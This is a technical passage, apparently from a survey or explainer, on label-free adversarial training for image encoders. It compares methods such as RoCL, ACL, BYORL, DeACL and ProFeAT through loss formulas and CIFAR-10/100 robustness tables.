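The attacker can raise this loss by making an image less similar to its other view or more similar to other images. In the four-view batch used earlier to illustrate SimCLR, the loss rises from 0.32 to 1.06 if the similarity to the positive falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and from 0.32 to 0.67 if the similarity to one negative instead rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The attack does both, which causes a difficulty discussed below.

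Training then minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{con}}(v,\{v',u\},N)+\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{con}}(u,\{v'\},N)$$

The left term pulls v towards both its clean partner v′ and its perturbed copy u. Because the two positives share one sum, the pull is stronger towards whichever is already more similar to v. If v has a similarity of 0.9 to v′ and 0.1 to u, with τ = 0.5, then in a large batch only about 17% of the pull is towards u. The right term adds a separate loss for the perturbed view, weighted by λ.

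Kim and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes through the data, using batches of 512 images, a temperature of 0.5 and λ = 1/256. Their attack took seven steps of about 1.8/255 each, within a limit of 8/255.

In shorter runs of 500 passes, pairing u with v instead of v′ in the right-hand term reduced robust accuracy from 36.71% to 29.97%, a surprisingly large drop for a term with a weight of 1/256. This may be because u and v share the same crop and colours, so the encoder learns less from matching them than from matching u with a differently altered view.

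### What RoCL achieves

The table gives results for a ResNet-18, using a linear probe trained on clean images if the network was trained without labels and the network's own classifier if it was trained with them. The attack is PGD under the ℓ∞ norm. TRADES is a supervised form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against agreement between the predictions for clean and perturbed images.

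| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.25% | 0.63% | 0.08% | 57.46% | 0.04% |
| RoCL | 83.71% | 40.27% | 9.55% | 56.13% | 19.31% |
| Supervised adversarial training | 81.63% | 44.50% | 14.47% | 53.97% | 20.09% |
| TRADES | 77.03% | 48.01% | 22.55% | 56.63% | 17.94% |

Including perturbed images in the contrastive loss raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from near zero to 40.27%, about four points below supervised adversarial training, but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points. The encoder was trained without labels and the probe without perturbed images, so the robustness must come from the representation. Increasing the PGD attack from 20 steps to 100 lowered robust accuracy only to 39.74%.

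Some of the paper's other accuracies look too high. RoCL kept 63.82% accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5, compared with 59.26% for supervised adversarial training. Neither method had trained against ℓ2 attacks. But doubling the ℓ2 limit from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered RoCL's accuracy by less than three points, compared with 13 for the supervised network. When accuracy barely falls as the limit doubles, the attack is often failing to find the harmful perturbations. The Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack left RoCL with 77.35% accuracy, nearly double its accuracy under PGD, so it was evidently much too weak to be informative.

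Kim and colleagues also tried RoCL's instance-wise perturbations on the supervised, adversarially trained network. Its accuracy fell to 47.25%, close to the 44.50% it kept when PGD attacked it directly. They take this as a sign that the instance-wise attack is strong. But the network's accuracy barely changed, at 47.42%, when the perturbation limit doubled to 16/255, although larger perturbations should do more damage. Perhaps much of the drop came from the random crops and colour changes applied before the attack.

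### Which loss should the attack raise?

The attack can use a different loss from the one that trains the encoder. Kim and colleagues kept the training loss fixed and generated perturbations using four measures of how far the perturbed view was from its partner.

| Loss used by the attack | Clean accuracy | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 83.71% | 40.27% | 9.55% |
| Squared error | 88.35% | 40.12% | 7.88% |
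| Manhattan distance | 84.40% | 21.05% | 1.65% |
| Cosine similarity | 73.49% | 9.30% | 0.06% |

They conclude that the contrastive loss is the most effective. At the standard limit, it has the highest robust accuracy by 0.15 points, but squared error is arguably the better choice because it is almost as robust and has 4.6 points more clean accuracy.

The poor result for cosine similarity is harder to explain. With only one positive, the contrastive attack differs from the cosine attack only in that it also pulls the image towards the negatives. Yet negatives aren't necessary for a good result, since squared error uses none and does as well as the contrastive loss. Squared error does depend on the length of the vectors, while cosine similarity does not. Whatever the reason, the choice of attack can determine whether label-free adversarial training works at all, even when the training loss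 stays the same.

### Separate statistics for clean and perturbed images

*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* introduced a similar method, ACL, in the same year. It compares three ways of adding perturbed views to SimCLR:

- **Adversarial to adversarial.** The attack perturbs both views, and the loss pulls the two perturbed views together.
- **Adversarial to standard.** The attack perturbs one view, and the loss pulls it towards the clean one.
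- **Dual stream.** The loss adds two terms of equal weight, one for the pair of clean views and one for the pair of perturbed views.

The researchers used the encoder from each method as the starting point for supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The table therefore shows how well each method prepares an encoder for that training, not how robust the frozen encoder is.

| Pre-training (ResNet-18) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
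|---|---|---|
| None | 79.90% | 49.36% |
| SimCLR | 81.57% | 49.97% |
| Adversarial to adversarial | 78.68% | 50.12% |
| Adversarial to standard | 80.82% | 52.11% |
| Dual stream | 82.19% | 52.82% |

SimCLR alone adds almost nothing to robust accuracy. Perturbing both views does little better, and it lowers clean accuracy below that of a network with no pre-training. According to the paper, matching two worst cases is too demanding and degrades the features. The dual stream, which keeps an ordinary contrastive task alongside the adversarial one, does best on both measures. Its robust accuracy is also three points higher than that of Selfie, an older self-supervised task that had already been combined with adversarial training. This supports the paper's conjecture that contrastive learning suits adversarial pre-training better than the older tasks, though the comparison covers only one of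 them.

These results depend on the network's *batch normalisation* layers. During training, each layer subtracts the batch's average from each value, divides by the batch's standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time it uses averages stored during training. Perturbed images look like clean ones but produce noticeably different averages inside the network. If both kinds pass through the same layer, the stored averages describe a mixture and fit neither. ACL therefore keeps separate normalisation parameters for clean and perturbed views, but uses the same convolutional weights for both.

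With a single set of normalisation parameters, the dual stream fell to 73.15% clean and 40.10% robust accuracy after fine-tuning, well below a network that had no pre-training. An ordinary linear probe on the frozen dual-stream encoder had 91.02% clean and 0.20% robust accuracy when the encoder used the clean set, and 79.76% and 30.31% when it used the perturbed set. The convolutional weights were the same in both cases. ACL therefore in effect trains two encoders that share most of their weights, only one of which is robust, and loading the wrong normalisation parameters removes nearly all the protection.

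*Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples* (2020) also gives clean and perturbed views separate normalisation layers, and updates the stored averages faster for the perturbed ones. The separation is not strictly necessary, as Kim and colleagues describe no such arrangement for RoCL, which still reached 40.27%.

### Training without negatives

RoCL and ACL both need negatives, and contrastive methods tend to need large batches to get enough of them. Attacking the examples increases the compute each batch takes. Gowal and colleagues started from BYOL, which needs no negatives, partly for this reason, and called the adversarial version BYORL ("Bootstrap Your Own Robust Latents").

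In BYOL, gradient descent updates only the *online* network, and the *target* network slowly copies it. Let θ be the online weights and ξ the target weights. After each training step,

$$\xi\leftarrow m\,\xi+(1-m)\,\theta$$

where m starts at 0.996 and rises to 1, so at first the target moves 0.4% of the way towards the online network at each step. Both networks have an encoder f and a projector g. The online network also has a *predictor* q, whose output should match the target's output for the other view.

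In BYORL, the target receives a clean view v′ and the online network receives a perturbed view v + δ. The loss is

$$L(v,v')=\max_{\delta\in S}\Big[2-2\,\mathrm{sim}\big(q_\theta(g_\theta(f_\theta(v+\delta))),\;g_\xi(f_\xi(v'))\big)\Big]$$

S is again the set of permitted perturbations. The loss is 0 when the two outputs point in the same direction and 4 when they point in opposite directions. PGD searches for the perturbation that turns the online output furthest from the target output, and the update then changes θ to bring their directions closer together. The method repeats this with the two views swapped and adds the two losses. Only the online encoder is kept after training.

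Gowal and colleagues also considered attacking through the target network, but found that this made training less stable. They again attribute the problem to batch normalisation, because the target's layers would have to process perturbed images using statistics that did not reflect those images.

BYORL's attack uses cosine similarity, which did badly in RoCL. The number of attack steps may explain the difference. Gowal and colleagues trained a wide ResNet-34 with different numbers of attack steps and tested the resulting models against a much stronger set of attacks, similar to AutoAttack.

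| PGD steps in training | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, 8/255 | 1.05% | 37.88% | 42.58% | 43.41% |
| Clean accuracy | 85.26% | 81.44% | 80.29% | 79.60% |

Training with five attack steps produced an encoder with almost no robustness. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to *gradient masking*, in which a network learns to make its gradients misleading. Short attacks that follow those gradients then fail, so the training loss falls even though a better search would still find harmful perturbations. They report that representation learning is more prone to this than supervised adversarial training. They settled on 40 steps with an adaptive step size, which gave 43.64%, and found no further improvement with 60 steps.

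Kim and colleagues' attack had only seven steps, which might have been too few for cosine similarity, though nobody seems to have tested RoCL with a longer cosine attack. ACL used five steps and did not fail in the same way, so the number needed depends on the loss and the step size.

Batch size is a weaker argument for BYORL than it looks, at least for small images. Gowal and colleagues trained BYORL on CIFAR-10 with batches of 512, the same size used for RoCL and ACL. When Kim and colleagues doubled RoCL's batch to 1,024, robust accuracy fell by about three points. BYORL also drops the negative examples, which are the main protection against collapse.

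### Why a constant encoder is a perfect defence

A collapsed encoder gives every image the same vector, so no attack can change its output, but that output is useless. Ordinary self-supervised methods already have to avoid collapse, and adversarial training favors it further by also rewarding outputs that stay the same under attack.

Contrastive methods use negatives to avoid collapsing to a constant encoder. In a batch of 512 images with two views each, every view has one positive and 1,022 negatives. A constant encoder gives every pair a similarity of 1, so the fraction in the loss is 1/1,023 and the loss is 6.93. An encoder with a similarity of 0.9 for positives and 0 for negatives has a loss of about 5.14 at a temperature of 0.5. An attacker cannot raise the constant encoder's loss, but that loss is already higher than the loss of an encoder that distinguishes images.

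BYORL's loss offers no such protection. If the encoder, projector and predictor are constant, the online and target outputs are identical, so the loss is 0, its lowest possible value, with or without an attack. BYORL avoids this solution because gradient descent changes only the online network, which has to predict the output of a target it cannot directly alter. *Scale-Aware Self-Supervised Learning for Segmentation of Small and Sparse Structures* (2026) describes this kind of asymmetry as the usual safeguard for methods without negatives. VICReg is more explicit and adds terms that penalise representations with too little variation.

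Gowal and colleagues considered passing both the clean and the perturbed view through the online network and rewarding agreement between the two predictions, in addition to agreement with the target. This encourages invariance but weakens the asymmetry, and they found that it increased the risk of collapse. Gradient descent can change both predictions, and the easiest way to make them agree is to make them constant.

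### When clean images follow their perturbed copies

Even with negatives, there is a conflict in the way RoCL treats perturbed views. The attack pulls a perturbed view towards other images, and training then tells the encoder that this view is a positive. Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, call the problem *identity confusion*. (InfoNCE is another name for the contrastive loss.)

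For example, suppose the representation of a clean aeroplane points at 0 degrees, that of a bird points at 90 degrees, and the attack has turned the perturbed aeroplane to 80 degrees. The loss pulls the clean aeroplane towards 80 degrees because the perturbed copy is a positive, and pushes it away from 90 degrees because the bird is a negative. These two forces nearly cancel. It would be better to bring the perturbed aeroplane back and leave the clean one where it is.

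Yu and colleagues' simpler remedy is to treat perturbed views as weaker positives. They replace the similarity between a clean output z and a perturbed output z̃ with

$$\mathrm{sim}_a(z,\tilde z)=a\,\mathrm{sim}\big(z,\mathrm{sg}(\tilde z)\big)+(1-a)\,\mathrm{sim}\big(\mathrm{sg}(z),\tilde z\big)$$

where sg again means that training treats the vector as fixed. The value is the same as that of ordinary similarity for any a between 0 and 1. Only the gradient changes, with a share a of the pull acting on the clean output and 1 − a on the perturbed one. At a = 0.5 the two move towards each other equally.

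In their experiments, values of a below 0.5 performed better than the symmetric version, though performance began to drop once a fell below 0.2. At a = 1, where only the clean outputs move, all the images collapsed to a single point. So negatives do not rule out collapse once training stops following the true gradient of the loss. The result also supports the idea that perturbed views pull clean ones towards other images.

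In a basic version of the method, fixing the value of *a* raised clean accuracy from 78.90% to 81.29% but left robust accuracy unchanged at about 50.2%. Yu and colleagues then increased *a* towards 0.5 as the distance between clean and perturbed outputs shrank during training. They reasoned that a perturbed view becomes an ordinary positive once the encoder can recognise it. This version raised robust accuracy by about one point, but its clean accuracy was only half a point above the original 78.90%.

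Their other remedy treats a perturbed view as a *hard negative* for the images it has come to resemble. Each negative pair is weighted by exp(sim/τ), which grows with the pair's similarity. If the perturbed aeroplane sits close to the bird, the loss pushes them apart strongly. As the encoder learns to separate them, their similarity falls and so does the weight.

This could make false negatives worse, because two photographs of aeroplanes are also very similar and would get a large weight too. Yu and colleagues estimate what the false negatives contribute, using the known positives and an assumed share of same-class images, and subtract it. Removing this correction lowered robust accuracy by about one point, while removing the weights lowered it by nearly three points and reduced clean accuracy from 81.34% to 76.93%.

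The table shows what these changes added to RoCL and to AdvCL, a later method that also uses pseudo-labels and high-frequency views. All the encoders are ResNet-18s with an ordinary linear probe, tested on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 83.84% | 38.98% |
| RoCL, weaker positives | 87.63% | 41.46% |
| RoCL, hard negatives | 84.14% | 40.00% |
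| RoCL, both | 85.69% | 42.96% |
| AdvCL | 81.35% | 51.00% |
| AdvCL, both | 83.15% | 52.65% |

Both remedies improve RoCL. Together they raise its robust accuracy by four points, and AdvCL's by less than two. On CIFAR-100, RoCL gains about four points and AdvCL about one.

The evidence that identity confusion is the cause is indirect. Yu and colleagues show that different images end up further apart under their losses, but any loss that pushes harder on negatives would do that. Kim and colleagues' attack-loss experiment gives some independent support. The squared-error attack moves a view away from its partner without aiming at any other image, and it gave RoCL 88.35% clean accuracy, close to the 87.63% that Yu and colleagues got by weakening the positives. Both changes helped in about the same way, as we would expect if aiming at other images damages the clean representations.

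### What the inner attack costs

Each PGD step needs one forward-backward pass through the network. SimCLR trains on two views of each image, which takes two such passes. RoCL uses seven passes for the attack and three for the update, about five times as many as SimCLR. ACL's dual stream attacks two views for five steps each and trains on four views, which takes seven times as many passes as SimCLR. BYORL attacks two views for 40 steps each and needs about 41 times as many passes as BYOL, not counting those through the target network.

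Kim and colleagues report that training RoCL for 1,000 passes through CIFAR-10 took 41.7 hours on two consumer graphics cards, although it did well after half as many passes. BYORL took 19 hours to train on 32 cores of Google's TPU accelerators, or three days for a wider network. For ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues used 128 cores and cut training to 300 passes.

Shortcuts that reduce computation are risky because of gradient masking, so later researchers mostly looked for other ways to reduce it. *Adversarial Momentum-Contrastive Pre-Training* (2020) replaced SimCLR with MoCo, which stores negatives from earlier batches. With an adversarially trained probe, its results after 200 passes through the data with batches of 256 were comparable to those of ACL after 1,000 passes with batches of 512. Yu and colleagues' losses add almost no training time. On two data-centre GPUs, each pass through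 CIFAR-10 took 101 seconds with both remedies and 96 without, while AdvCL took 182.

Starting from a robust encoder shortens the supervised training that follows. A network pre-trained with ACL reached 47.38% robust accuracy after one pass of adversarial fine-tuning, while a randomly initialized network needed 74 more passes to match it. But the pre-training took 1,000 passes, so it saves computation only if people reuse the encoder many times.

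### Starting from a trained encoder

Many of the newer methods avoid adversarial pre-training from scratch. FARE starts with the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with their captions, and fine-tunes it against perturbations without labels or text. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), FARE keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder as a reference. The attack perturbs an image to move its representation away from the one the frozen copy gives the clean image, and training reduces the distance between them.

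The frozen copy discourages collapse because it gives different images different representations, which a constant encoder would match poorly. Its representations are fixed targets, so perturbed images cannot pull them towards those of other images. The drawback is that the new encoder has to reproduce how the old one arranges images, presumably including distinctions that depend on fragile patterns. CLIP was also trained on captions, so the complete system is not label-free in the sense that RoCL is.

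FARE has become a standard baseline. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) treats it as the leading adversarial fine-tuning method and reports that a newer method, R-Adapt+, does better by concentrating on the encoder's early layers. Against a gradient-free attack, R-Adapt+ was 10.4 points more accurate than FARE at 2/255 and 8.8 points more accurate at 4/255. Its clean accuracy was also 10.8 points higher.

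Research on the label-free attack has continued with ASTrA, a 2025 method of self-supervised adversarial training that uses adaptive attacks (cited in *VanillaBench*, 2026). For users who can't change the encoder, *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) proposes training a robust pre-processor to put in front of it. This avoids retraining a large model, but like the purifiers discussed earlier, it leaves the encoder itself as vulnerable as before.

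## How close does label-free training come to training with labels?

When Kim and colleagues tested RoCL on CIFAR-10 with PGD, its robust accuracy was about four points below that of supervised adversarial training. The gap is much wider under AutoAttack. In a later comparison, a RoCL network had 39.54% accuracy under PGD but only 23.38% under AutoAttack, which was 24 points below a supervised network's. Newer label-free methods have closed nearly all of that gap with standard supervised training, but they still trail the best supervised results.

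### One comparison under one attack

In *ProFeAT*, Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024) compare the main methods. They evaluated each one, along with TRADES, their supervised baseline, using a frozen encoder, a linear probe trained on clean, labelled images, and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. They copied most of the older ResNet-18 results from earlier papers.

The table includes three newer methods. DynACL gradually weakens the random image alterations during training. DeACL and ProFeAT use an ordinary self-supervised encoder to teach a robust one. The PGD figures for DynACL and its extension DynACL++ come from *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023).

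| Training (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, with labels | 83.74% | 49.35% | 47.60% |
| RoCL | 79.90% | 39.54% | 23.38% |
| ACL | 77.88% | 42.87% | 39.13% |
| AdvCL | 80.85% | 50.45% | 42.57% |
| DynACL | 77.41% | 48.40% | 45.04% |
| DynACL++ | 79.81% | 49.21% | 46.46% |
| DeACL, as first reported | 80.17% | 53.95% | 45.31% |
| DeACL, different teacher | 80.05% | 52.97% | 48.15% |
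| ProFeAT | 81.68% | 49.55% | 47.02% |

Ranking methods by PGD accuracy is misleading. The original DeACL scores 4.6 points higher than TRADES under PGD but 2.3 points lower under AutoAttack. Addepalli and colleagues treat a large gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy as a sign of gradient masking. The gap is 16 points for RoCL, 8.6 for the original DeACL, 2.5 for ProFeAT and less than 2 for TRADES. Yu and colleagues tested their improvements to RoCL and AdvCL only with PGD, so their results can't be compared with the AutoAttack column.

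AdvCL's result also depends on outside data, because the method takes its pseudo-labels from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. When Luo and colleagues replaced that network with one trained only on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy fell to 37.46%, about the same as ACL's.

The best label-free ResNet-18s are now about as robust as those trained with TRADES, though their clean accuracy is two to four points lower. Their ranking is less certain, because DeACL gained 2.8 points when Addepalli and colleagues retrained it with their own teacher, which is more than the difference between most of the newer methods.

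On WideResNet-34-10, a network with about four times as many parameters, ProFeAT also catches up on clean accuracy.

| Training (WideResNet-34-10) | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, with labels | 85.50% | 51.59% | 59.87% | 25.72% |
| DynACL++ | 80.97% | 45.50% | 52.60% | 20.58% |
| DeACL | 83.83% | 48.85% | 52.92% | 23.82% |
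| ProFeAT | 87.62% | 51.95% | 61.08% | 26.81% |

ProFeAT and TRADES are best read as tied in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. ProFeAT leads by 0.36 points, but its results varied by about 0.2 points between runs, and the paper doesn't report how much TRADES varied.

TRADES is also a modest standard to match, since it dates from 2019. By 2024, the best supervised networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results, had passed 70% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at the same limit. None of the label-free methods above comes near that figure, but the supervised networks were also much larger than theirs and trained on far more data, including many millions of generated images.

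### Image alterations that are too strong

Luo and colleagues trace much of the original gap to the random alterations that contrastive learning uses. Strong crops and colour changes help an encoder group images by class because they create the overlaps between images that Zhang, Wang and Wang described. Supervised adversarial training usually uses only small shifts and horizontal flips.

One of two ways strong alterations can harm robustness is by making the training images less like the test images. An encoder that is stable around small, oddly coloured crops may not be stable around whole photographs. By a standard statistical measure of the distance between two sets of images, the alterations used in contrastive training moved CIFAR-10's training images about six times as far from the test images as those used in supervised training did.

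Altered images from different classes can also become nearly identical. If no pixel value differs by more than 16/255 between two images, an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can turn both into the same picture halfway between them, and no classifier can then label both correctly. CIFAR-10 images from different classes always stay further apart than that under the supervised alterations. Under the contrastive ones, the smallest distance is close to zero, partly because some crops contain only black or only white. This smallest distance depends on a single pair of images, so it doesn't show how often such clashes occur in training.

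Luo and colleagues tested the explanation by varying the strength s of the alterations. At s = 1, a crop may keep as little as 10% of the image, while at s = 0.5 it keeps at least 55%. At s = 0, the only alteration is a horizontal flip. ACL's AutoAttack accuracy was 37.62% at s = 1 and 41.79% at s = 0.5, which was roughly the best compromise. Ordinary supervised adversarial training reached 46.23%.

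DynACL starts with strong alterations, which help the encoder learn useful features, and weakens them as training goes on:

$$s(t)=1-\Big\lfloor \frac{t}{K}\Big\rfloor\frac{K}{T}$$

t counts passes through the data, T is the total number of passes, and K is the number of passes between changes in strength. With T = 1,000 and K = 50, the strength falls by 0.05 every 50 passes. DynACL also shifts weight from ACL's clean loss to its adversarial loss. The two losses start with equal weight, and by the end the adversarial loss has more than four times the weight of the clean loss.

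DynACL++ then adds a short final stage. It clusters the images by their representations, uses each image's cluster as its label, and trains the encoder with TRADES on those labels for about 25 passes.

Each of these changes helped when tested separately. DynACL's training raised ACL's AutoAttack accuracy from 37.62% to 45.04%, the clustering stage alone raised it to 43.24%, and the two together raised it to 46.46%. DynACL also borrows a slowly updated second encoder from BYOL, but Luo and colleagues report that most of the improvement came from the changing schedule. Holding the alterations constant reduced DynACL++'s accuracy to 40.76%, while leaving out the change in loss weights reduced it only to 44.81%.

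BYORL gives weaker support for this explanation. Gowal and colleagues found that its robust accuracy was nearly the same across a range of colour-distortion strengths, and their best setting would have added only 0.34 points. If strong alterations are the main obstacle, cropping may lower robust accuracy more than colour distortion does.

DynACL was also still improving after 2,000 passes through the training data, whereas supervised adversarial training began to lose robustness on test images after about 100 passes and eventually lost 12 points.

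### Learning the features first

*Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) attributes the gap to trying to learn useful features and robustness at the same time. The two goals call for different settings, so a method that does both at once has to compromise. Self-supervised learning usually needs strong alterations, a projector and only a light penalty on large weights, while adversarial training works better with mild alterations and a heavier penalty.

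Their method, DeACL, separates the two. It first trains an ordinary SimCLR encoder, the *teacher*, without any attacks. It then freezes the teacher f₁ and trains a second encoder, the *student* f₂, to minimise

$$-\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f_2(x),f_1(x)\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f_2(x+\delta),f_2(x)\big)$$

The left term makes the student's representation of a clean image point in the same direction as the teacher's. The right term, with λ = 2, limits how much an attack changes the student's representation. Five steps of PGD find the perturbation δ that turns the student's output furthest from the teacher's representation of the clean image. The teacher's vector replaces the label, and the loss has the same form as TRADES. Pulling the perturbed image's representation directly towards the teacher's vector worked less well.

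The separation also saves computation. Suppose self-supervised learning needs ten times as many training steps as supervised learning, and each adversarial step takes six times as much computation as an ordinary one. Doing self-supervised and adversarial training at once then takes about 60 times as much computation as ordinary supervised training, while doing one after the other takes about 16 times as much, because the long self-supervised stage involves no attacks.

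DeACL's success fits the explanation but does not isolate the cause, because the second stage changes the loss, the alterations and the weight penalty at once. One test showed that the student doesn't need to inherit the teacher's weights. A student that started from random weights reached 44.63% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 45.31% for one that started as a copy of the teacher.

Fixed targets may also make short attacks safer to train with. BYORL had almost no robustness after training against five-step PGD attacks. But when Addepalli and colleagues cut the attack from five steps to two for both DeACL and ProFeAT on CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy fell by less than one point. The methods differ in other ways, so fixed targets may not be the only reason.

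Kowalczuk and colleagues chose DeACL's loss partly because it needed little enough compute to use on large encoders. They fine-tuned the DINO encoder with it, and that encoder's CIFAR-10 probe fell to 2% accuracy when PGD attacked the classifier's loss. A method that does well on small networks trained on CIFAR-10 may therefore give little protection elsewhere.

### A student that should not copy its teacher

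Moving from ResNet-18 to the larger WideResNet-34-10 raised DeACL's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.7 points, compared with 4 points for TRADES. Addepalli and colleagues argue that DeACL's student network copies its teacher too closely. SimCLR trains the teacher to tell individual images apart, so the teacher's final representation emphasises the features that help with that. But the student needs a representation that separates classes and resists perturbations, and a larger student can copy the wrong emphasis more exactly.

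In the first test, on CIFAR-100 without any attacks, a self-supervised teacher with 70.85% accuracy produced a student with only 64.90%. A supervised teacher with 69.96% accuracy produced a student with 71.73%. Because the two teachers were about equally accurate, the lower accuracy of the self-supervised teacher's student came from what that teacher had learned to do.

Adding a projector to the student removed the loss in accuracy. The student now had to match the teacher only at the projector's output, so its representation could differ from the teacher's. The student's accuracy rose to 73.14%, above the teacher's. The average cosine similarity between the two representations fell from 0.94 to 0.19, but was 0.92 at the projector's output.

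ProFeAT builds on this result with three changes to DeACL:

- **Projector.** The teacher and student both use the projector left over from SimCLR training, which stays frozen. The obvious design would copy the teacher at the projector's output and enforce stability in the representation. But training then gave a collapsed encoder or one with no robustness, so ProFeAT applies both losses in both places.
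- **Alterations.** The student receives strongly altered images, while the teacher receives the same images with only small shifts.
- **Attack.** The perturbation maximises both the distance from the teacher and the movement of the student's own representation.

Addepalli and colleagues tested these changes separately on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-34-10. They used GAMA, an attack that usually gives results close to AutoAttack's in much less time.

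| Changes to DeACL | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (GAMA) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.90% | 24.66% |
| Projector | 57.66% | 25.04% |
| Alterations | 52.83% | 27.13% |
| Attack | 51.80% | 24.77% |
| Alterations and attack | 55.35% | 27.86% |
| All three (ProFeAT) | 61.05% | 27.41% |

Most of the improvement in clean accuracy comes from the projector, while most of the improvement in robustness comes from the stronger alterations. The most robust version has no projector. So copying the teacher too closely explains much of DeACL's loss in clean accuracy, but little of its remaining weakness under attack.

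The benefit from stronger alterations seems to contradict DynACL, which gained robustness by weakening them. ProFeAT may benefit because its student always has a reliable target, the teacher's vector for a nearly intact copy of the image. In ACL, the encoder has to learn from two distorted copies, neither of which may show much of the object. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

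### When labels are scarce

Every probe in these comparisons was trained on all the labels, 50,000 for CIFAR-10. Label-free training is more useful when few images have labels.

The usual alternative is *pseudo-labelling*. An engineer trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to guess labels for the rest, and then trains a robust network on all the images with supervised adversarial training. This works well if the guesses are mostly right. But if a classifier trained on 500 images guesses right 60% of the time, about 19,800 of CIFAR-10's other 49,500 training images get a wrong label. The errors also tend to be systematic. If the classifier labels most deer as horses, the robust network will learn to do the same, and adding more unlabelled deer images won't correct it.

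In results quoted by Luo and colleagues, the clean accuracy of UAT++, a pseudo-labelling method, fell from 70.79% with 10% of CIFAR-10's labels to 41.88% with 1%. Its accuracy under PGD fell from 50.43% to 30.46%. With 1% of the labels, DynACL++ still had 51.30% accuracy under PGD and 46.95% under AutoAttack. ACL did nearly as well, with 45.65% under AutoAttack, so most of the benefit came from robust pre-training in general rather than from anything specific to DynACL++.

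BYORL avoids the problem because its encoder never trains on guessed labels. Gowal and colleagues used 500 labels, 1% of the total, to train a linear classifier on the frozen encoder. At an ℓ2 perturbation limit of 128/255, the classifier's robust accuracy was 65.43%, compared with 69.24% for a supervised network trained with every label. When they added 500,000 unlabelled images from another collection and widened the encoder, robust accuracy with the same 500 labels rose to 75.50%, above the best published result with all the labels, which was 72.91%.

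The extra images affect that comparison, because together with the wider network they added ten points. Using all 50,000 labels instead of 500 added only about two more. BYORL with 500 labels also matched or beat pseudo-labelling with 5,000 to 10,000 labels.

ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 are harder to resist. BYORL was up to twice as accurate as pseudo-labelling when labels were scarce, but trailed it by a few points when they were plentiful. Its robust accuracy of about 43% with all the labels and no extra images is only roughly comparable with the ResNet-18 results above, because both the network and the attack were different. Gowal and colleagues suggested that the self-supervised task might need milder image alterations under this threat model, two years before DynACL put a similar idea into practice.

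On ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, BYORL reached a robust accuracy of 45.44% with all the labels, 41.58% with a tenth of them and 31.57% with a hundredth. The best supervised result the researchers knew of was 47.00%. Standard supervised adversarial training had reached 39.7%. That figure was measured under a weaker attack, which favored the supervised method, but BYORL had the advantage of a wider encoder, a ResNet-50 four times the usual width.

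### Self-supervision as an aid to labelled training

Self-supervision can also help when every image has a label. In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues added a second output to an adversarially trained classifier for a self-supervised task. In one version, the network sees an image rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and predicts the angle. Training adds the loss on this task to the usual classification loss. They reported better robustness than with adversarial training alone.

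*On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon, 2021) found that the benefit of self-supervision depends on how the self-supervised task is used in training and on the size of the test perturbations. The study trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and tested them at a range of ℓ2 limits.

| Training | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 88.98% | 78.52% | 64.46% | 34.05% | 8.13% |
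| Self-supervised task on clean images | 90.57% | 78.78% | 62.17% | 28.80% | 4.09% |
| Task on images attacked through the classification loss | 90.20% | 80.31% | 66.18% | 34.91% | 6.28% |
| Task on images attacked through both losses | 89.07% | 79.77% | 66.15% | 36.55% | 7.50% |

Adding the self-supervised task on clean images raises clean accuracy but makes the network less robust to perturbations larger than those used in training. Kucer and colleagues report that accuracy on these larger perturbations falls further when the self-supervised loss has more weight. Using both losses to find the perturbations works better, which they attribute to the greater variety of attacks, but the gain is at most 2.5 points in this table. Plain adversarial training is still the most robust at the largest perturbation limit.

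The choice of task made little difference, since a jigsaw puzzle, in which the network works out how the pieces of an image were shuffled, gave a similar boost. But applying the task the wrong way could lower accuracy. When the researchers replaced the original images with rotated ones instead of adding a separate rotated batch, accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 fell from 44.69% to 36.60%.

Self-supervision can also come before the labelled training. In 2020, Tianlong Chen and colleagues pre-trained networks adversarially on several older self-supervised tasks, including rotation and jigsaw puzzles. The resulting encoder was not robust enough to use frozen, since a probe on it kept only 16.07% accuracy under AutoAttack in Addepalli and colleagues' comparison. It was more useful as a starting point for supervised adversarial training. Kucer and colleagues confirmed that benefit, but found that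 it disappeared if the later training also included a self-supervised task.

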